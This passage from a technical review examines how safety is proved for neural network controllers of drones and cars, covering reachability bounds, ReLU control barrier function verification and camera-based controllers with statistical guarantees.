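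Safety over the first K steps is also weak evidence of safety over later ones. On the planar drone with fixed obstacles, the baseline MBPPO controller was safe for 50 steps from 99.9% of sampled starts, but for 500 steps from only 84.5%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is "clearly weaker" than forward invariance, but argue that their method is more pragmatic and keeps the system safe for the entire episode in practice. The evidence for safety over the entire episode comes from their tests.

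VSRL also checks the state only at discrete time steps, so its proofs do not rule out a drone clipping the corner of an obstacle between steps.

### From the network model to the real system

The dynamics networks are small, with two ReLU layers of 6 to 16 units each. Wu and colleagues assume that each network is known exactly during verification, and they give no bound on how much it differs from the equations of motion.

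Even a small error can matter over many steps. Suppose that the network's prediction for one step is always within δ of the true next state, and that one step of the controlled network multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L. After k steps, the prediction is off by at most

δ · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

For L = 1.05 and k = 50, this is 209δ. An error of 1 millimetre per step could grow to 21 centimetres, about twice the width of the 10-centimetre moving obstacles. If the controller pulls trajectories together, with L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 10δ. A proof for the real system would need a δ that holds over the whole region, and would have to enlarge the forbidden regions by the resulting margin.

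Model error is a particular concern for the 3D drone, whose network follows the setup of Dai and colleagues' inaccurate drone model.

### Later work

Other groups have since used reachability bounds in training without a separate reward. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, train controllers entirely on terms computed from the bounds, such as their distance from the goal, overlap with obstacles and volume. In one comparison, which supports the idea behind VSRL, a simulated vehicle behaved almost the same with a large or a small weight on the volume term, but the large weight gave much tighter bounds. For a drone with six state variables, the bounds avoided all obstacles for 20 steps of 0.4 seconds, or 8 seconds in total. However, the drone model was simpler than the one in VSRL because it leaves out tilt and lets the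 controller choose the acceleration in each direction. Chaudhury and colleagues caution that a controller trained with penalties in the loss may still violate its specification. In such cases, they suggest bounding several steps at once and training different controllers for different starting states, both ideas from VSRL.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) addresses the loss of information between stretches and the gaps between steps. Its program, DiffReach, describes a reachable set by a linear function of the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error, so it keeps track of how the coordinates depend on each other. It accepts differential equations as well as networks and can bound the whole path between two control updates. Shen and Chou used DiffReach to train models and controllers,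 gradually increasing the horizon as VSRL does, and to plan for a real robot that pushes a T-shaped object. Their largest test had 72 dimensions. They represent sensing errors, model errors and disturbances by a box of possible states at the start of each plan. This box does not by itself cover errors that the model makes at later steps, though frequent replanning limits how long these can build up.

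A reachability proof can sometimes extend to all time. If every state reachable at step k+1 lies in the set of states reachable at step k, the step-k set is forward invariant. For the system x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) from the introduction, the interval [−1, 1] becomes [−0.5, 0.5] after one step, so one step is enough to prove invariance. Chaudhury and colleagues added a term to the loss that encourages this containment, and for one simulated vehicle the bounds at step 23 fell inside those at step 22. VSRL could use the same test in lane following, where the forbidden states stay the same. With moving obstacles, the set would also have to avoid all their later positions.

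*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses this test in ReachECO, a program that repairs a trained controller after a failed safety proof. ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. When the reachable set touches a forbidden state, it looks for other actions that would have avoided that state. If no action at that step would have, as when a car can no longer brake in time, it goes back one step and tries again. It then changes the action only in the affected cells, whereas retraining a network can introduce new failures elsewhere. Under stated conditions, the search always ends and returns either a certified controller or "unknown".

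In a task where a car must not hit the vehicle ahead, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for all time, in 19 seconds on average. The proofs use sound bounds on the differential equation and cover the time between control updates, so they avoid the error that a network model would introduce. In another task, a controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. Changing the controller's action in 39 cells was enough to prove it safe. Some of those cells may have been flagged only because the bounds were loose. Kresse and colleagues tested low-dimensional systems and say that handling larger ones is the most important remaining challenge.

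Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) pose the clearest challenge to VSRL's fixed horizon in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a small invariant set around a resting point, where a simple linear controller is provably safe. They then train a backup controller to bring the system into that set quickly, without passing through forbidden states. While the system runs, a program simulates the backup from the current state and restricts the main controller to actions after which the backup would still work. For example, a car may accelerate towards a wall only while it could still brake in time. Because the system can always switch to the backup, it stays safe for as long as it runs.

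This avoids the search for a large invariant set that Wu and colleagues considered so difficult. The backup needs no proof, since the simulation shows directly whether it works from the current state, and the simulation follows only one trajectory instead of bounding a whole set. On a drone with ten state variables, Yun and colleagues report 100% safety and higher performance than all their baselines. But their method requires exact equations of motion without random disturbances, a control rate fast enough to keep the checks valid between updates, and enough computing power to run the simulation during operation. A control barrier function, the type of certificate that Vorobeychik and his co-authors had studied in 2023, restricts the main controller's actions.

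## Barrier functions and camera-based controllers

VSRL's proofs cover at most 80 steps, and its controllers receive the exact state of the system. Two other papers from Vorobeychik's group each remove one of these restrictions. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues showed how to check certificates proving that a system stays safe for all time. In 2025, Ma and colleagues studied controllers that receive only camera images, and accepted a probabilistic guarantee.

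### How a barrier function keeps a system safe

A control barrier function b gives each state a number. The states with b(x) ≥ 0 form a set D, which must not contain any forbidden state. Zhang and colleagues study systems whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. If b has a gradient ∇b everywhere, a system that starts in D stays there as long as the controller always picks an action with

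∇b(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(b(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left side is the rate at which b changes. Deep inside D, b may fall quickly. The limit tightens as b approaches zero, and on the edge of D, b may not fall at all.

Suppose a robot at position x moves at speed u towards a wall at x = 1. With b(x) = 1 − x and α(s) = s, the condition becomes u ≤ 1 − x, so the robot's speed may not exceed its distance from the wall. The robot can keep approaching the wall but never reaches it.

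A barrier function works with any controller. At each moment, a filter replaces the controller's proposed action with the closest one that meets the condition. The controller needs no proof of its own, but somebody has to prove that such an action always exists. If b is a trained neural network, some states on the edge of D may have no permitted action that keeps b from falling.

As with other continuous-time certificates, the guarantee can fail if the filter updates only at intervals.

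### Escaping through a kink

When the actions have no limits, the condition can fail on the boundary of D only where the action has no effect on b and b decreases on its own. The usual test checks for such points but skips the kinks of a ReLU network, where b has no gradient, even though a system can still leave D through a kink.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with two state variables:

- x₁ changes at the rate x₁ + u
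- x₂ changes at the rate −x₁ + 5x₂

Their candidate is b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which a ReLU network with four neurons can represent exactly. D is then a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), well inside the safe region, which is a disc of radius 3. Wherever b has a gradient, changing u by 1 changes b's rate of change by 1, up or down. A large enough action can therefore always make b rise there, and the candidate passes the test.

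At the corner (0, 1), however, x₂ grows at rate 5 whatever the action, so no action can keep b from falling there. Just left of the corner, the controller needs u of about 5 or more to keep b from falling, which pushes the state right, while just right of it the controller needs u of about −5 or less, which pushes the state back. The problem also extends well into the diamond. From (0, 0.5), x₂ rises at a rate of at least 5x₂ − 1 as long as the state stays in D, so the system leaves D within 0.2 time units under any controller.

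Some kinks are harmless. At the corner (1, 0), for example, the action u = −2 moves the state down and left along the edge of the diamond, where b stays at zero.

The exact condition separates the two cases. D is invariant if and only if, at every point on its edge, there is a permitted action and a linear piece of b touching that point such that

1. the action moves the state into that piece or along its border;
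2. b does not fall on that piece.

At (0, 1), entering the piece on the right requires u ≥ 0, but keeping b from falling there requires u ≤ −5, so no u can do both. The piece on the left has the same conflict with the signs reversed. The proof uses Nagumo's theorem, under which a closed set is invariant if the direction of motion at its boundary never points out of the set. Zhang and colleagues' contribution was to work out which directions count as pointing out when a ReLU network gives the boundary corners.

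### Checking every piece of the edge

Their algorithm has three steps.

1. It cuts the state space into small boxes, bounds b on each with linear bound propagation, and keeps the boxes where b might be zero.
2. In each remaining box, it uses interval arithmetic to find the neurons that might switch on or off, and lists the linear pieces they could produce. A linear program discards the pieces that do not reach the edge of D. The algorithm then lists the places where the remaining pieces meet.
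3. For each piece and each intersection, it searches for a counterexample: a point at which no permitted action meets the exact condition, or one that lies in the forbidden region.

The search in step 3 is awkward because it looks for a point where no control input u satisfies the inequalities. Zhang and colleagues use Farkas' lemma, by which a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them, with nonnegative weights, is a contradiction. At the corner (0, 1), the inequalities −u ≤ 0 and u ≤ −5 add up to 0 ≤ −5. The solver can therefore search for a point together with weights that produce a contradiction there.

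The researchers trained barrier functions with existing methods and compared their verifier with dReal and Z3, two solvers for logical formulas. The table shows some of the results.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Linear pieces | Zhang and colleagues | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux (polynomial) | 2 | 1 × 20 | 13 | 0.43 s | 0.36 s |
| Darboux | 2 | 1 × 64 | 47 | 2.0 s | over 3 h |
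| Darboux | 2 | 2 × 512 | 1,150 | 620 s | over 3 h |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree | 3 | 1 × 128 | 5,695 | 185 s | over 6 h |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree | 3 | 2 × 64 | 6,545 | 3.3 h | over 6 h |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 3 × 32 | 207,405 | 3.9 h | not applicable |
| Eighth-order system | 8 | 1 × 16 | 37 | 35 s | over 3 h |

Of the 24 networks the solvers could run on, dReal finished three and Z3 one. They could not handle the spacecraft because they need an explicit formula for the controller, which a filter does not have.

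Requiring a fixed controller can also cause false alarms. For one aircraft network, dReal found a state at which the original controller would make b fall at a rate of 1.30. With no steering, b would have risen slightly, so the barrier function was valid there, and a filter would have overridden the controller.

The benchmarks differ in their number of state variables, but only the aircraft, which has three, is a nonlinear system with a controller. The spacecraft and the eighth-order system are linear, which makes step 3 much easier, and the Darboux and eighth-order systems have no control input.

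### The cost of listing the pieces

Finding the pieces takes far longer than checking them. For the aircraft network with two layers of 64 neurons, finding them took all but 18 seconds of the 3.3 hours. The number of boxes in the grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten divisions per variable, two variables require 100 boxes and eight require 100 million.

Hongchao Zhang and Andrew Clark, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, addressed this problem a year later in *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which trains the network so that its boundary has fewer pieces. It adds a loss term that penalises differences between the on-off patterns of neighbouring points near the boundary. On a spacecraft network with four layers of eight neurons, this cut the number of pieces from 6,371 to 627 without reducing D's coverage of the safe region. On one aircraft network, the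 same setting reduced coverage by 6%.

SEEV also replaces the grid with a search along the edge. It draws a line from a safe point to a forbidden one, finds a piece where the line crosses the edge, and flips one neuron at a time to find the neighbouring pieces. Before solving the full problem for an intersection, it runs quicker checks, such as whether b rises with no control input. For the eighth-order system, SEEV verified a network with four layers of 16 neurons in 22 seconds, while the 2023 method timed out after three hours. The gain on the spacecraft was smaller, from 299 seconds to 60.

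The intersections can add many checks, because n pieces that meet at a point form 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten pieces. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, prove that a verifier can skip the intersections if the system has a fixed controller. It is enough to check that b does not fall on any full-sized piece of the edge, including the piece's own border. If the motion at a corner violates the condition for one of the pieces, then by continuity it also does so at nearby points on that piece.

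This argument fails when the controller has not yet been fixed. In the diamond example, each side of the corner (0, 1) has an action that works, and the conflict appears only when one action has to work for both sides. Ren and colleagues' result therefore does not replace the 2023 condition for control barrier functions, but it does apply once a continuous controller is fixed.

Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks on systems with two to six state variables, proved 17 valid and showed the other seven were invalid. The 2023 method verified five, all on the two-variable system, and returned "unknown" or ran out of memory on the rest. The new method was faster in all but one of the cases that both completed, but it took 8.6 hours for a network with only 24 neurons on a six-variable system. They did not compare the new method with SEEV.

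They also point out a weakness in the 2023 proofs. Step 3 certifies a piece if the solver's best attempt at a counterexample fails, but this is conclusive only if the solver has found the true optimum. On nonlinear problems, ordinary solvers often stop at a worse solution. SEEV's theorem avoids this by assuming that dReal solves these problems. Ren and colleagues also use dReal to confirm their nonlinear results.

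All of these methods check the edge of D, but a filter also needs a suitable α for the interior. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) imposes the barrier condition on the whole region. It shows that α can consist of two straight lines that meet at zero, which leaves only two slopes to find.

### A network in place of the camera

A barrier filter requires the system's state, but a car that steers by camera has only an image. No equation describes how the car's position, the weather and the road surface combine to produce that image. Ma and colleagues assume known equations of motion for the vehicle and train a model to stand in for the camera.

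The substitute is a conditional generative adversarial network. One network, the generator, turns a state s and a list z of random numbers into an image. The list z represents everything that the state leaves out, such as lighting and road texture. A second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real.

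The proofs assume that for every state and every real scene, some z makes this generator produce an image within a distance ε of the real one. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, starts from a single state and bounds all the states the vehicle could reach in K steps if the camera could deliver any image within ε of a generated one. This is a worst case, in which the lighting may change completely from one step to the next. If the assumption holds, the real images are among those covered, so the bounds contain the vehicle's real path.

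Covering every starting state as well, as VSRL does, would be too expensive with images. Ma and colleagues instead draw N starting states at random and verify each one separately. If V of them pass, then with confidence 1 − δ, a new random start is safe for K steps with a probability of at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

They call this a semi-probabilistic guarantee, because it is statistical over the starting states and worst-case over the images.

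The experiments use N = 2,000. With δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.030, so the guaranteed probability is about 97.0% even if all 2,000 starts pass, and it falls to 92.0% if 1,900 pass. Ma and colleagues do not state which δ they used.

Much of the missing 3% arises because the formula has to work for any number of failures. When there are none, a direct calculation like the one for VSRL's test runs gives a stronger guarantee. If p is the true share of passing starts, the chance that all 2,000 pass is p²⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% unless p is at least 99.85%. Guaranteeing 99.9% would take about 1.8 million successful starts with the formula and about 3,000 with the direct calculation.

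Either way, the probability is an average over starting positions, so the remaining few per cent could be a fixed set of positions from which the vehicle leaves its lane every time. RESPO's lane-following controller would score well on this measure because its 80-step proof left out only a few starting regions. The bound also holds only if the vehicle's starting positions in actual use follow the same distribution as the sample.

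### Training and experiments

Training starts from a controller that imitates a conventional, hand-tuned one. The loss has a term that keeps the new controller close to the original and a term that penalises the verifier's upper and lower bounds on the distance from the centre of the lane. The program stores the starting states with the worst bounds and trains on them more often. The horizon K grows in stages, as in VSRL.

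Ma and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- In the flight simulator X-Plane 11, an aircraft taxis at constant speed. The generator trained on 20,000 images, with the aircraft up to 10 metres from the centre line.
- In the driving simulator CARLA, a car follows its lane. The generator again trained on 20,000 images, from several towns and under varied conditions.
- In a miniature city, a real F1Tenth car, one tenth of full size, follows its lane. The researchers adapted the CARLA generator using 400 images that they had labelled by hand.

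The baselines were RESPO, VSRL and SAC-RCBF, which builds a control barrier function into reinforcement learning. The new controllers earned about as much reward as the baselines over 200-step runs from 100 random starts. Ma and colleagues report that the guaranteed probability was significantly higher than for any baseline over the horizons they tested. They present these results only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to state precisely.

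### Does the generator cover every real image?

Ma and colleagues do not measure ε or give a value for it. They say the assumption requires, in practice, enough training data and a rich enough generator. The guarantee covers the generated images, but without a value for ε, it extends to the real camera only if that assumption holds.

One could test the assumption by taking new labelled photographs, searching for the z that best reproduces each one, and recording the remaining distance. The largest distance would give only a lower bound on ε, because the assumption covers every possible scene, including those with a pedestrian or a patch of glare that appears in none of the photographs.

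A statistical version would be easier to support, but its errors add up over a run. If 99.9% of real images at each step lie within ε of a generated one, up to 2% of 20-step runs could include an image that the proof does not cover, in addition to the 3% from the sampling of starts.

The generator is also very small, producing greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels from the state and ten random numbers. For a given state, only those ten numbers vary the 128 pixels, so ε has to cover any variation they miss, including the noise in each pixel. A larger ε makes the verifier's bounds looser. To speed up verification, the researchers trained a simpler network to copy the original generator, and this copying can add further error. They list the low resolution, the lack of colour and the small number of random inputs as limitations.

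Other researchers have continued to verify vision-based controllers through learned models. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a deterministic model, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a stochastic one. With either model, researchers still need to show that it matches the real camera.

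### Purely statistical verification

If some statistical risk is acceptable, one can also drop the neural network verifier and rely on simulation. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, do this for controllers that read the state directly. They start with a small region that a linear controller provably keeps safe, according to a linear model. They then train a neural controller on simulated runs from that region, test it on new random runs, and enlarge the region if the controller passes. They add any failures to the training set.

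For the final region, they state with 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs violate a safety limit or fall short of a minimum reward. By the same calculation as above, 459 runs without a failure are enough to support this claim, regardless of the number of state variables, so the method could handle a drone with twelve state variables, for which VSRL's proofs covered only 15 steps.

The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the initial ones for cartpole and 224 times as large for the drone. These figures differ mostly because cartpole has four state dimensions and the drone has twelve. Both correspond to an average increase of about 57% along each axis, since 1.57⁴ is about 6 and 1.57¹² is about 224. The initial regions had a stronger guarantee, because the linear proof covers all time and every state in the region, though only for the linear model.

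Curcio and colleagues sample the disturbances as well as the starting states, so their tests can miss a rare disturbance. In Ma and colleagues' method, the verifier has to cover every image the generator can produce, however unlikely. Repeated testing adds another risk, because each test has up to a 1% chance of passing a controller that fails too often, and the training loop may run many tests before one succeeds. Unless the confidence level accounts for this, the true confidence in the final controller is below 99%.

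Their hardware tests give some evidence that the larger regions are useful. In a flight cage with a powerful fan, a real drone failed to complete its route with the linear controller but succeeded with both versions of the neural controller. Neural controllers from the first training stage, which the researchers had tested only on the small initial region, could not complete the route even in a detailed simulation. Training the drone's controllers took 14 to 32 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores.
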